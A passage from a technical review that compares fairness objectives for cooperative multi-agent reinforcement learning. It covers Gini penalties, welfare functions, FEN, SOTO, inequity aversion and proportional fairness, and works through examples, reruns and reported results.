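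Busa-Fekete and colleagues take the function from a 1981 paper by the economist John Weymark and write it for costs, so the largest weight goes to the largest cost and a lower score is better. With the same weights, the score is the mean times (1 + G), so costs of 6, 4 and 2 score 44/9. They state that 1 minus the ratio of the score to the mean gives the Gini coefficient. That is true for rewards, but for costs it gives the wrong sign (here −0.222), an error that does not affect their algorithm.

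### How a penalty differs

Multiplying W by the number of agents gives the total times (1 − G). If the team reward R is that total, this equals R − R·G, which is a Gini penalty weighted by the team's output. This avoids several problems with a fixed weight.

The weighted sum's penalty for inequality grows with the box counts, whereas a fixed penalty matters less as they grow. Whether the robots have delivered 6, 4 and 2 boxes or 60, 40 and 20, one more box adds 1/3 to the score if it comes from the busiest robot and 5/3 if it comes from the least busy. If the reward per box changes from 1 to 100, all scores rise by the same factor, so the designer has no λ to adjust. At the start of an episode, the weighted sum is 0 and doesn't require dividing zero by zero. A single box from one robot raises the score to 1/3, whereas with λ = 5 the same box gave the team −2.33.

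The most important difference is that a subtracted penalty can reward a team for leaving useful work undone. Suppose that each sub-task earns 1, that the program subtracts the penalty once, and that a team's three agents can complete either 4, 4 and 4 sub-tasks or 6, 4 and 4. The uneven division has a total of 14 and a Gini coefficient of 2/21, so it scores 14 − 2λ/21, against 12 for the even division. Once λ exceeds 21, the even division scores higher, although the team completes two fewer sub-tasks and no other agent gains.

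The welfare function never does this, because every weight is positive. With the Gini weights, W is 4 for the even division and 38/9, or about 4.22, for the other. Two of the policies compared earlier delivered 4, 3, 3 and 3, 3, 3 boxes. A penalty with λ = 20 made the second best, but any generalized Gini welfare function ranks the first higher.

If the penalty weight is a multiple of the total, extra work by the busiest of n agents raises the score only if that multiple is below n/(n − 1). For three agents the limit is 1.5, which gives the threshold of 21 for a total of 14.

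The welfare function, however, does not guarantee any level of equality. Under the Gini weights, a division of 10, 4, 3, which has a Gini coefficient of 0.275, scores 37/9 and beats 4, 4, 4, because the busiest agent's six extra sub-tasks outweigh the one that the least busy agent loses. With steeper weights, the busiest agent must gain more to offset the same loss, but some such trades still raise the score.

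The function is also suitable only when more is better for each agent, as with income or sub-tasks that the designer counts as output. If sub-tasks are a burden, as in a hospital, moving from 4, 4, 4 to 6, 4, 4 gives one worker two more chores, and a designer might reasonably prefer 4, 4, 4 despite the lower output. A version of the function that treats sub-tasks as a burden would rank 4, 4, 4 higher, but it would rank 0, 0, 0 higher still. That version can't replace the team reward on its own, so a designer who cares about both output and burden still has to combine two objectives.

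### Equality multiplied by productivity

A related approach multiplies equality by output. Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020), in *The AI Economist*, used such a product to train a simulated government. Four agents gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses. They differ in skill, earning between 11.3 and 22.2 coins per house. Ten times per episode, a planner sets tax rates for seven income brackets, and the program divides the revenue equally among the agents. The planner's reward is the step-by-step change in

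total coins × (1 − G · n/(n − 1))

where G is the Gini coefficient of the agents' coins after tax. The factor n/(n − 1) makes equality 0 instead of 1/n when one agent owns everything. The agents do not receive this reward. Each maximizes its own utility, which rises with its coins and falls with its labour, so fairness enters only through the taxes.

Over ten training runs, the planner's policy raised equality by 47% and lowered productivity by 11% compared with a free market without taxes. This implies that the product of equality and productivity rose by about 31%. The product was also 16% higher than under a tax formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. Dividing all income equally brought almost perfect equality, but productivity fell so far that the product was much lower.

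The comparison with Saez somewhat favors the planner, because the planner was trained to maximize the same product used to score both. The Saez formula maximizes a different welfare function, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge. In a revised version of the paper, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) report a 12% gain over Saez in a four-agent world. They also warn against applying the results to any real economy.

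As a side effect, the rescaling by n/(n − 1) makes the implied penalty just large enough that extra income the richest agent keeps adds nothing to the score. Written as a weighted sum of incomes sorted from poorest to richest, the product has weights of 2(n − i)/(n − 1), which for four agents are 2, 4/3, 2/3 and 0. For three robots, incomes of (4, 4, 4), (4, 4, 6) and (4, 4, 60) all score 12. With two agents, the product is twice the poorer one's income.

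In the simulated economy, the planner can still benefit from the richest agent's work by taxing that agent. Taking one coin from the agent and dividing it equally among all four raises the product by 1. A team of robots usually can't redistribute completed sub-tasks, so training on the rescaled product would give the busiest robot no reason to do more. Leaving out the factor n/(n − 1) solves this, because the product is then n times the welfare function with Gini weights.

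This equivalence holds only if equality and output describe the same quantity. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, the benchmark for language models that distribute tasks, measures equality in task counts and output as return on investment. It multiplies the two so that a very unequal allocation would not score well. Yet a rule that gave tasks to the agents with the best returns scored 31.24 with an equality of only 0.25, because its return was more than twice that of the best-ranked language model, DeepSeek-V3-0324, which scored 30.13. A rule that always chose the agent with the fewest tasks scored 36.46. A high product therefore does not show that an allocator has balanced the two goals.

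### Scoring averages instead of single outcomes

Busa-Fekete and colleagues show why computing a welfare function after every step and using the result as an ordinary reward can fail. They study a bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses one of several options with unknown average results. Each choice brings a vector of costs, one for each objective. The goal is a low generalized Gini score for the learner's average cost vector over all rounds.

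Suppose that a battery has two cells. Controller A wears the first cell by 1 unit per hour and does not wear the second, and B does the reverse. Controller C wears both by 0.6. With two objectives, the Gini weights are 3/4 for the more worn cell and 1/4 for the other, so an hour of A or B scores 0.75 and an hour of C scores 0.6, where lower is better. A learner that scores each hour separately will choose C. But using A half the time and B the other half wears each cell by 0.5 per hour on average, which scores 0.5.

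The best policy here is a mixed strategy, which chooses among the options with fixed probabilities. Scoring single outcomes can fail even when a single option is best. If a fourth controller wore down one cell or the other at random, each hour would score 0.75, but the long-run average would score 0.5. The scores differ because the function is not linear, so the average of many scores is not the score of the average.

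Busa-Fekete and colleagues therefore estimate each option's average costs and adjust the probabilities directly. After trying every option once, their algorithm picks one using the current probabilities, updates its cost estimates, and changes the probabilities in the direction that lowers the score of the estimated average. It also keeps every probability above a minimum that shrinks over time, so it continues to learn about options it rarely uses. They prove that after T rounds, the gap to the best mixed strategy is roughly proportional to 1/√T. No algorithm can guarantee better, up to logarithmic factors.

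They compared this method with one that solves a linear program in every round. On artificial problems with 5 or 20 options and 5 or 10 objectives, the gap approached zero for both methods over 100 repetitions. The linear program typically did better for the first 5,000 rounds of the harder problems, but it needed much more computation.

In the battery experiment, the options were control strategies, and the 12 objectives covered the cells' charge, temperature and ageing. On average over 100 runs, both methods learned mixed strategies that were far better than any single controller. This supports the case for optimizing averages, but the experiment used a single learner instead of a team. Busa-Fekete and colleagues only mention that each objective could represent a different agent's payoff.

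### Welfare functions in deep reinforcement learning

*Learning Fair Policies in Multi-Objective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Weng and Zimmer, 2020) applied the idea to policies represented by neural networks. It adapted standard algorithms to maximize functions of long-run returns, such as the generalized Gini welfare function, according to *Beyond Scalar Welfare* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026). The work still involved a single agent.

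Zimmer and colleagues extended the approach to teams. They apply the welfare function to the agents' expected returns, so fairness only has to hold on average and agents can take turns over several episodes. Each policy update combines the agents' advantages, which measure how much better an action turned out than expected. With the generalized Gini function, the worst-off agent's advantage gets the largest weight, so other agents may learn to give up some of their own reward to help that agent.

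This makes learning difficult early in training, because an agent that has not yet learned to collect anything receives a signal that depends mostly on others and doesn't show whether its own actions caused a good or bad result. Zimmer and colleagues address this with an architecture called SOTO (Self-Oriented Team-Oriented networks), which gives each agent two policies. The self-oriented policy learns to increase the agent's own reward. The team-oriented policy learns to increase welfare, and its inputs include the self-oriented policy's action probabilities and the estimated returns of neighbouring agents. At first the agents always use the self-oriented policy. The share of the time they use it then falls steadily, reaching zero halfway through training.

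The main tests had five runs per method. In Jiang and Lu's Matthew effect game, where successful agents grow larger and faster, SOTO had higher total income and equality than a version without the self-oriented policy. A version whose self-oriented policy had random, untrained weights also did worse than SOTO, which suggests that the benefit came from what that policy had learned and not from the extra inputs.

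In a simulation of nine traffic signals, SOTO with the generalized Gini function had the lowest waiting times. FEN, which pushes agents towards the team's average, had the longest total waiting time, although its waiting times were more equal than those from random signals. Zimmer and colleagues suggest that when several agents chose badly, the average fell, and the others then worsened their own results to stay close to it. A welfare function doesn't reward agents for worsening their own results in this way.

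*Towards Fair and Efficient Policy Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2025) drops the second policy. Its method, FAPPO, adds the generalized Gini function to proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how much a policy changes in each update. Each agent learns independently, and a variant lets agents share information during training. The paper reports higher totals and lower inequality than SOTO and FEN in the Matthew effect game and in a small grid world with three agents.

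The evidence consists of bar charts in a short conference abstract. Siddique and colleagues write that they use the team reward to approximate each agent's own reward. Taken literally, this would give every agent the same return, and the welfare function would reduce to a multiple of the team's return, with no incentive for fairness. But the charts show different rewards for different agents, so the program may have used individual rewards.

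### Conflicting results on job scheduling

The evidence for SOTO became less clear when Nguyen and colleagues retested it. One of their tasks was job scheduling, in which four agents on a small grid must share one resource. The table compares their results from 100 runs with the original results from five. Utilization is the share of time the resource is in use, and the next two columns give the shares of the agents that used it least and most.

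| Source | Method | Utilization | Least | Most | CV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zimmer and colleagues | Independent learners | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 1.64 |
| Zimmer and colleagues | FEN, team average known | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Zimmer and colleagues | SOTO, Gini | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| Zimmer and colleagues | SOTO, Gini, fully decentralized | 0.87 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 1.07 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Independent learners | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 1.56 |
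| Nguyen and colleagues | FEN | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.62 | 1.04 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | SOTO, Gini | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 1.71 |

In the original test, the Gini version of SOTO divided the resource almost equally. In the rerun, one agent used it nearly all the time and the worst-off agent got nothing. The coefficient of variation was 1.71, close to the maximum of 1.73 for four agents. Independent learners, which each maximize only their own reward, shared the resource more equally than this.

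The agents reached this outcome because they failed to learn a better-scoring policy, not because the welfare function favors it. With SOTO's original weights, four agents that each use the resource 23% of the time score about 0.21, while one agent that uses it 98% of the time scores about 0.06.

It is unclear why they failed. Independent learners gave similar results in both papers, so the task was probably much the same. But the results changed for WQMIX, an algorithm without a fairness term, as well as for SOTO. WQMIX combined high utilization with the worst inequality in the original comparison, but had low utilization (0.35) and a CV of only 0.22 in the rerun. This suggests that the settings or implementation differed.

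SOTO may be especially sensitive to such differences because it starts with selfish policies and moves away from them on a fixed schedule. If training ended too early, the agents would still behave much like independent learners. Nguyen and colleagues say they used the same number of steps and equivalent configurations for all methods, but they do not explain why SOTO failed. They had developed a competing method, though that alone does not make their baseline wrong.

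Even the original results show that the method depends on communication. In the fully decentralized version, where agents exchange information only with their neighbours during training, the worst-off agent used the resource 2% of the time. When agents could communicate freely, the simpler version without a self-oriented policy did slightly better than SOTO, with a CV of 0.10. The self-oriented policy therefore seems useful in harder tasks but not in every task.

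### Proportional fairness

Proportional fairness, a rule from telecommunications, also favours the worse off. It adds up the logarithms of the agents' outcomes, which gives the same ranking as multiplying the outcomes. Under multiplication, 6, 4, 2 scores 48, while 4, 4, 4 scores 64 and 6, 4, 4 scores 96. Like the generalized Gini function, proportional fairness favours an even division of a fixed total but never rewards discarding useful work.

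The weights, however, depend on how much each agent has rather than on its rank. When three agents have 6, 4 and 2, a small gain for the worst-off agent counts three times as much as the same gain for the best-off one, because it is three times as large in percentage terms. The rule belongs to the α-fairness family, in which a parameter sets the strength of the aversion to inequality.

Logarithms require positive outcomes. If one agent's outcome is zero, the score is minus infinity, however well the others do, and if it is negative, the score is undefined. Zimmer and colleagues could not use α-fairness directly for traffic signals because the agents' rewards were negated waiting times. The generalized Gini function can handle negative outcomes.

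*Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (Xu, Braud and colleagues, 2026) applies proportional fairness to agents that also have interests of their own. Each agent maximizes the logarithm of its own expected return plus an altruism weight times the sum of the logarithms of the others' expected returns. In a prisoner's dilemma, two players get 3 each if both cooperate, while a player who defects alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 1. By the paper's formula, if the other player cooperates, cooperating scores higher on this objective than defecting when the altruism weight is above about 0.26. At a weight of 1, all agents share the same objective.

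They tested the method in Cleanup, where apples grow only if somebody cleans the river. Seven agents trained for 300,000 steps in 100-step episodes. With an altruism weight of 1, teams trained on proportional fairness collected about 120 apples per episode by the end. Teams trained on the plain sum of returns collected about 40, with a Gini coefficient near 0.8. In those teams only two agents learned to harvest, while the others cleaned or did nothing.

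The plain sum rewards the number of apples collected, which is also how the experiment measured efficiency. Yet agents trained on the sum collected a third as many apples as those trained on the fairness objective. The best policy for the fairness objective can't collect more apples than the best policy for the sum, so the fairness objective must have helped the agents learn. Xu and colleagues suggest that agents trained on the sum are rewarded for apples that others collect, whatever they do themselves, and so settle into poor roles. Proportional fairness reduces this problem by dividing each agent's learning signal by its expected return.

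In a second experiment, however, Xu and colleagues varied the altruism weight and found that fully cooperative teams, with a weight of 1, had the fewest apples and the highest Gini coefficient. A weight of 0.7 gave the most apples. The Gini coefficients all lay between about 0.05 and 0.2, so even fairly selfish agents shared the apples quite evenly.

Xu and colleagues note that with only seven agents, apples were plentiful, which made the test of fairness easier. They have no proof that the method converges, and their MAPPO-based version departs from their theory. Their Gini coefficient counts the apples each agent eats but not the cleaning it does.

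## Who receives the fairness signal, and when

A Gini penalty on contributions lowers every agent's reward by the same amount. The penalty depends on how much each agent did, but an agent can't tell from its own reward whether it did too much or too little. This is an example of credit assignment, the problem of working out whose actions caused a shared result.

Suppose the three robots have delivered 6, 4 and 2 boxes, and the busiest and least busy then each deliver one more in the same step. The counts become 7, 4 and 3, and the Gini coefficient falls from 0.222 to 0.190. With λ = 5, the lower penalty adds 0.16 to every robot's reward. If the busiest robot had waited, the coefficient would have fallen further, to 0.154, so that robot gets a fairness bonus even though its delivery made the division less even than it would otherwise have been. The middle robot gets the same bonus for doing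 nothing.

Shared losses mislead agents in the same way. *Cooperative Game-Theoretic Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via the Core* (2025) gives an example in which two agents' joint action is 5 points worse than expected. A method that gives both agents this signal discourages both of their actions, even though the first agent's action is 5 points better than expected when averaged over its partner's possible actions.

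Most remedies for the credit-assignment problem change the learning algorithm. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) lists several, including methods that split the team's predicted return into one part per agent and methods that compare each action with a counterfactual baseline. It also says that researchers have paid less attention to how a shaping reward, such as a fairness term, distributes credit.

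A difference reward could do this for the Gini penalty by comparing the coefficient with and without each robot's latest box. In the example, it would subtract 0.18 from the busiest robot's reward, add 0.33 to the least busy robot's, and leave the middle robot's unchanged. The calculation takes little compute because the program already has the counts. Inequity aversion and the Fair-Efficient Network also give each agent its own signal, but they compare the agent with its teammates.

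### Envy and guilt

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, adapted a model that the economists Fehr and Schmidt had proposed in 1999 for people who dislike unequal outcomes. Agent i, one of n, receives

Uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(n − 1) · (sum of max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0)) − β/(n − 1) · (sum of max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0))

where r is an agent's own reward and the sums run over all other agents j. The first penalty, which Hughes and colleagues compare to envy, grows with the lead of the agents ahead of agent i. The second, which they compare to guilt, grows with agent i's lead over those behind.

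They got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05. At these values, agents with rewards of 6, 4 and 2 would receive 5.85, −1.05 and −13. Each gap between two agents counts once as envy for the agent with less and once as guilt for the agent with more. The Gini coefficient's numerator adds up the same gaps, so the method can be seen as penalizing the two agents involved for each gap instead of the whole team.

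In a game with many steps, agents earn rewards at different times, so comparing their rewards at a single step would make little sense. Hughes and colleagues therefore compare running totals in which each reward counts for less as time passes. Every agent can observe all of these totals.

They tested the method with groups of five agents in two games, Cleanup and Harvest. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when more uncollected apples are nearby, and never grow back in an area where the agents have picked every apple. In both games, an agent can fine another, which lowers its own reward by 1 and the target's by 50.

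Guilt worked best in Cleanup, where groups of only guilty agents collected far more than selfish groups, and envy did not help. A guilty agent that is ahead can reduce its penalty by cleaning, since this creates apples for the others. But only two of the five agents consistently did a lot of cleaning, so the method did not spread the work evenly.

In Harvest, guilt helped only a little, while envy helped much more, even when just one agent in five was envious. That agent fined those who took too many apples, and they learned to take fewer. The fines used up a large part of the gain.

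Timing was essential in both games. Free-riding rewards an agent immediately but does its damage later, so agents have difficulty learning the connection. The envy and guilt terms penalize inequality as it arises, and the benefit disappeared when Hughes and colleagues delayed these signals.

Envy can also lead agents to destroy rewards. In a two-player test, one agent could press a button that removed the other's uncollected apples. Pressing it earned no apples, so selfish agents didn't press it, but envious agents pressed it when the other agent had started with more.

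Hughes and colleagues warn that guilty agents are easy to exploit, and that guilt works only if most of the group has it. This matters less in a team whose designer trains every member. A bigger obstacle is that the formula needs individual rewards. If agents receive only a shared team reward, the gaps between their rewards are all zero, so the designer would have to compare sub-task counts instead. If sub-tasks are a burden, the envy and guilt terms swap roles, and the agent that has done the most has cause for envy.

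Kim and Sycara describe inequity aversion as using fairness to improve cooperation. Jiang and Lu object that better cooperation may raise the agents' total reward without dividing it fairly, and their method makes equality an explicit goal.

### The Fair-Efficient Network

In Jiang and Lu's Fair-Efficient Network (FEN), agent i learns from the reward

(ū/c) / (ε + |uᵢ/ū − 1|)

where uᵢ is the agent's average reward per step so far, ū is the mean of these averages over all agents, and c is the most an agent can earn in one step. The small constant ε, 0.1 in the experiments, prevents division by zero. The numerator grows with the team's output, and the denominator grows as the agent moves away from the team average in either direction.

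Suppose four agents share a resource that yields 1 per step to whoever occupies it, and that it is always in use, so ū is 0.25. An agent that occupies it exactly a quarter of the time receives a reward of 2.5. At 30% of the time the reward is 0.83, and at 50% it is only 0.23, the same as for an agent that never gets the resource. This reward has no penalty weight to set, but ε has a similar effect, since a larger ε makes deviations matter less.

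Because the reward is the same above and below the average, an agent must know both uᵢ and ū to tell whether to raise or lower uᵢ. In large teams, agents can estimate ū by "gossip", in which neighbours repeatedly exchange estimates and move them closer together.

Jiang and Lu prove that if all agents follow optimal policies over an infinite horizon, they use the resource fully and share it equally. In their reward, they treat ū as nearly independent of any one agent's actions. This is reasonable when other agents will take whatever one agent leaves, but less reasonable for a team in which a task one agent skips may stay undone.

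A single policy has trouble learning from this reward, because the best action in a given situation depends on how the other agents have fared. FEN therefore gives each agent a controller and four sub-policies. Every 25 or 50 steps, the controller picks a sub-policy to control the agent. The controller learns from the fair-efficient reward, while one sub-policy learns only to maximize the agent's ordinary reward. The other three learn to behave differently from one another, which gives the controller alternatives when the agent should hold back.

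The table shows results from three experiments, each with five training runs per method. In "shared average", every agent receives the mean of all the agents' rewards. "FEN, single policy" uses the same reward as FEN but has no controller.

| Method | Resource use | CV | Ghosts eaten | CV | Products | CV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish agents | 96% | 1.57 | 791 | 0.86 | 19 | 0.38 |
| Inequity aversion | 72% | 0.69 | 702 | 0.80 | 19 | 0.27 |
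| Shared average | 84% | 0.75 | 527 | 0.86 | 9 | 0.63 |
| FEN | 90% | 0.17 | 830 | 0.06 | 48 | 0.10 |
| FEN, single policy | 57% | 0.22 | 251 | 0.06 | 15 | 0.18 |

The first pair of columns shows results from job scheduling. When agents were selfish, one used the shared resource 88% of the time and the worst-off agent never used it. With FEN, each agent used it between 18% and 28% of the time, and total use was six percentage points lower.

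In the Matthew effect game, FEN nearly eliminated inequality, with each agent eating between 79 and 94 ghosts. Its total was also higher than that of selfish agents (830 ± 22 against 791 ± 62), but this difference is less certain because the ranges overlap. Sharing takes little away from the team's total in this game because an agent stops growing after 22 to 28 ghosts under Jiang and Lu's settings. Any ghosts it eats beyond that would help a smaller teammate more.

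In the manufacturing plant, five agents collect gems of three types. Each agent needs a different combination of gems to make its own part, and a product requires one part from every agent. The agent that makes the fewest parts limits the number of products, so output here requires balance rather than competing with it. A product takes 12 gems, so FEN's 48 products would use 576 of the 700 available, matching the published 82% utilization. The figures for the other methods don't fit as well. For example, the selfish agents' 19 products would use 33% of the gems, but the published figure is 28%.

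The single-policy results show that FEN depends heavily on its controller. The reward alone produced fairly even shares but low output, and training in the Matthew effect game took about 6,000 episodes instead of 300. The three alternative sub-policies seem less important. When Jiang and Lu replaced them with random actions after training in that game, the total was 834 and the CV was 0.08, although the worst-off agent's count fell from 79 to 66.

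The comparison with inequity aversion is less informative because Jiang and Lu used the α and β values that had worked best for Hughes and colleagues in other games. They acknowledge that these settings might greatly affect performance.

### The rerun of job scheduling

Nguyen and colleagues reran FEN on job scheduling in 2026 as a baseline for their own method, which enforces a fairness constraint. FEN's agents used the resource about as much as before but shared it much less evenly, with a CV of 1.04 instead of 0.17.

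Selfish agents had almost the same CV in both papers (1.57 and 1.56), so the task itself was probably similar. Chance is also unlikely to explain the difference, because Jiang and Lu's average CV of 0.17 is almost three standard deviations below the rerun's mean (the standard deviation between runs was 0.32). Their formula for the CV divides by n − 1 instead of n, but with four agents this raises the CV by only about 15%, and theirs was lower than the rerun's.

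Zimmer and colleagues had earlier tested FEN on the same task and found it less fair than their own method, SOTO. They also gave FEN the information about neighbours that SOTO uses, but this did not help in the Matthew effect game. In all three comparisons on job scheduling, FEN was fairer than selfish agents, but by widely varying amounts. Nguyen and colleagues do not explain the difference, which could depend on FEN's settings, such as ε and how often the controller chooses.

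### When to charge the penalty

If the program sets the Gini coefficient to 0 when no agent has contributed, the coefficient rises to 0.667 as soon as one agent in a team of three completes the first sub-task. A penalty applied at every step can then make starting work less rewarding than staying idle.

Suppose each sub-task earns 1 and λ = 1. In the step that completes the first sub-task, the team receives 1 − 0.667 = 0.333. If nobody completes another in the next step, the team loses 0.667 and is worse off than if it had done nothing. The table is for a team that completes a sub-task every five steps and shares the work as evenly as possible.

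| Sub-tasks | Counts | Gini | Penalty over five steps | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.667 | 3.33 | −2.33 |
| 2 | 1, 1, 0 | 0.333 | 1.67 | −3.00 |
| 3 | 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | −2.00 |
| 4 | 2, 1, 1 | 0.167 | 0.83 | −1.83 |
| 5 | 2, 2, 1 | 0.133 | 0.67 | −1.50 |
| 6 | 2, 2, 2 | 0 | 0 | −0.50 |
| 7 | 3, 2, 2 | 0.095 | 0.48 | 0.02 |

This team must complete seven sub-tasks to score higher than a team that stands still, and an untrained team will rarely complete that many. If it completes only one, at step 10 of a 50-step episode, its total reward is 1 − 41 × 0.667, or about −26.3. Early in training, the agents may therefore learn that completing sub-tasks lowers their reward.

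If the program applies the penalty once, at the end of the episode, the same lone sub-task leaves the team with 0.333. Starting work is then worthwhile for any λ below 1.5, whereas a penalty at each of the 41 remaining steps would require λ to be below about 0.037.

Ekpo and colleagues' formula includes the penalty in the reward for each time step. If their program followed the formula as written, their hospital teams faced this problem at λ = 1 and λ = 4. The problem can't be the main reason for the teams' low success rates, though, because specialized teams did about as badly with no penalty.

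A penalty applied at the end of an episode is harder to learn from, because agents must connect it with choices they made much earlier. Discounting also weakens it. With a discount factor of 0.98, a penalty at the end of a 50-step episode keeps only 37% of its value when discounted back to the first step. The delay experiments of Hughes and colleagues suggest that late signals can fail altogether, although those signals concerned rewards in social dilemmas, not shared work.

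A compromise is to penalize only the change in the coefficient at each step, much as Zheng and colleagues rewarded their simulated tax planner. With λ = 1, the first sub-task brings a reward of 0.333, and the second and third bring 1.333 each if different agents complete them. Without discounting, the changes add up to the final coefficient, so the total penalty is the same as with a single penalty at the end, but the team gets feedback sooner. A heavy penalty, such as λ = 5, can still discourage agents from completing the first sub-task.

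A designer may also care about fairness during the episode for its own sake. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2023) compares two ways to send 80,000 vaccines to two countries over four months. In one plan, country A receives 20,000 in each of the first two months and country B receives 20,000 in each of the last two. In the other, each country receives 10,000 every month. Both plans end with equal totals, but the first has a Gini coefficient of 0.5 after one month, 0.5 after two and 0.167 after three.

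Fairness can be assessed at the end of a process, at regular intervals, at every step, or whenever some condition is met, such as the delivery of another million doses. A penalty at every step suits cases in which temporary inequality does harm. When three robots are moving boxes, it may penalize only the harmless inequality that arises because one of them has to go first.

### What the agents need to observe

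An agent can respond to a fairness term only if it knows how the work has been divided so far. Alamdari and colleagues give the example of handing out 24 doughnuts, one at a time, to three children who eat theirs immediately. The current situation doesn't show who has had the fewest, so a fair decision depends on the history. This makes the problem non-Markovian, whereas standard learning algorithms assume that the current state contains everything relevant. Adding each child's doughnut count to the state solves this.

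Siddique, Li and Cao (2026), in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, show how past rewards can change which choice is right. A learner serving two users has so far earned 10 for the first and nothing for the second. It can now give them 0 and 10, or 5 each. Its welfare function puts a weight of 0.8 on the worse-off user and 0.2 on the other. Without past rewards, the first option scores 2 and the second 5. With past rewards included, the totals are (10, 10) and (15, 5), which score 10 and 7. A learner that can't observe past rewards would choose 5 each and leave the earlier inequality in place.

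The agents in FairSkillMARL's hospital do not observe the sub-task counts, so the same action can bring different penalties in two situations that look identical to an agent.

Full running totals cause difficulties in long tasks because the number of possible states grows without limit, as Kumar and Yeoh (2025) prove in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*. If each of three robots can deliver at most one box per step, then after 1,000 steps each robot's count has 1,001 possible values, which gives about a billion combinations.

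Kumar and Yeoh address this by giving older amounts less weight. At each step, the program multiplies an agent's old total by a factor below 1 and adds the new amount. With a factor of 0.9 and at most one box per step, no total can exceed 10, however long the task lasts. They report that a learning agent found fair policies with these discounted totals but failed with undiscounted ones as the horizon grew. In an episode of only 50 steps, undiscounted totals stay small, so discounting is hardly necessary.

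Fading also changes what counts as fair. Suppose Alice works alone for ten steps and Bob then joins. With full totals, an allocator that favours the worse off gives Bob everything until he catches up, although Alice took nothing from him. With fading totals, it returns to equal treatment sooner, but it would also stop correcting for a real injustice that happened long enough ago.

Kumar and Yeoh write that, to their knowledge, nobody had used discounted past rewards to learn fair behaviour. But Hughes and colleagues' inequity-averse agents could observe running totals of rewards that follow the same update rule. Hughes and colleagues used these totals to compare rewards that arrive at different times, and did not study how the totals limit the number of states.

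### Fair on average or in every episode

A team can divide its work evenly over many episodes but unevenly in each one. Let x be the agents' (or other parties') outcomes in an episode and W a function that scores them for fairness and output. The designer can maximize either of two quantities:

- scalarized expected return: W(average of x), which scores the average outcomes;
- expected scalarized return: average of W(x), which scores each episode and then averages the scores.

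The scalarized expected return and the expected scalarized return are equal when W is a weighted sum with fixed weights, but fairness measures are not linear. *Fairness in Cooperative Multiagent Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning using the Expected Scalarized Return* (Chouaki, Beynier and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which W is the product of two outcomes. One policy always produces (5, 5), so it scores 25 on both measures. Another produces (11, 0) or (0, 11) with equal probability. Its average is (5.5, 5.5), so its scalarized expected return is 30.25, but its expected scalarized return is 0 because someone gets nothing every time.

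Requiring fairness in every episode can lower both parties' average returns. In another of their examples, one policy yields (5, 2) or (3, 4) with equal probability, and a second yields (8, 0) or (1, 7), also with equal probability. The second is better for both parties on average, at (4.5, 3.5) against (4, 3), but its expected scalarized return is only 3.5, against 11 for the first.

The choice between fairness in each episode and fairness over many episodes depends on whether the same parties return for later episodes. Three robots that work together every day can take turns being the busiest, but a surplus of electricity tomorrow does little for a neighbourhood that has none today. Chouaki and colleagues cite power supply as one reason to seek fairness in each episode.

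A Gini penalty applied in each episode belongs to the second type, so it discourages turn-taking between episodes. If three robots take turns delivering all twelve boxes, each has delivered twelve after three episodes, but the team has been penalized for a Gini coefficient of 0.667 in every episode. Zimmer and colleagues' method instead scores expected returns and would treat this rotation as perfectly equal.

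Chouaki and colleagues also built a learning algorithm that aims for fairness in every episode. They tested it on a task in which agents deliver limited resources to different types of household. Fairness here concerns outcomes among the household types rather than among the agents. Each agent chooses its actions based on what it has observed and the reward the team has accumulated for each type.

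The fairness score is the lowest ratio, across household types, of the share of that type the agents served to the share in a proportional solution. With two agents and two types, the median score over five training runs reached about 90%, and the agents finished in fewer than 300 steps. A central controller and a team in which each agent served one type were equally fair but needed about 350 and 400 steps, respectively.

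In a version with three agents and three types, each agent tracked only the rewards from its own deliveries. The team was as fair as one that tracked the global total, but finished in 180 steps instead of 380. Chouaki and colleagues attribute this to easier credit assignment. But none of the compared methods was trained on the scalarized expected return, so the experiments don't test whether the choice between the two criteria made the deliveries fairer.

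The two views can differ widely, as FairSkillMARL's results show. In one set of specialized teams, the agents' average shares of 33.25%, 36.61% and 30.14% give a Gini coefficient of 0.043, but the published coefficient is 0.27. In a team of three, a coefficient of 0.27 means a gap of about 40 percentage points between the busiest and least busy agents.

A note in the appendix to Ekpo and colleagues' paper supports averaging as the explanation. According to the note, both the Gini coefficients and the agents' shares are averages over the last 100 episodes. The natural reading is that the program computed a coefficient for each episode and then averaged them, though Ekpo and colleagues do not say so outright or comment on the gap.

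Even so, the nearly equal average shares do not prove that the agents took turns, because the averages also combine several training runs. Short episodes could also raise the Gini coefficient. These teams succeeded only 11% of the time, and if a team completes just two sub-tasks, its Gini coefficient is at least 0.333 however the agents divide the work.

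## Choosing how much fairness should count

The weight λ in a Gini penalty is an exchange rate between fairness and output, and nothing in the task determines what it should be. With a reward of 1 per box and λ = 5, lowering the team's Gini coefficient by 0.2 is worth as much as delivering one more box.

### Why λ has no natural value

The Gini coefficient is a unitless number between 0 and 1, but the team reward is in the task's units, such as boxes delivered or patients treated, so the weight λ has to change whenever the reward per box does.

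Longer episodes have a similar effect. A team that delivers 6, 4 and 2 boxes scores higher than one that delivers 4, 3 and 3 for any λ below about 12.9. If an episode lasts ten times as long and every count grows tenfold, both Gini coefficients stay the same, but the difference in output grows from 2 boxes to 20, so the threshold rises to about 129. A penalty applied at every step would grow with the episode, but it can discourage an untrained team from starting work.

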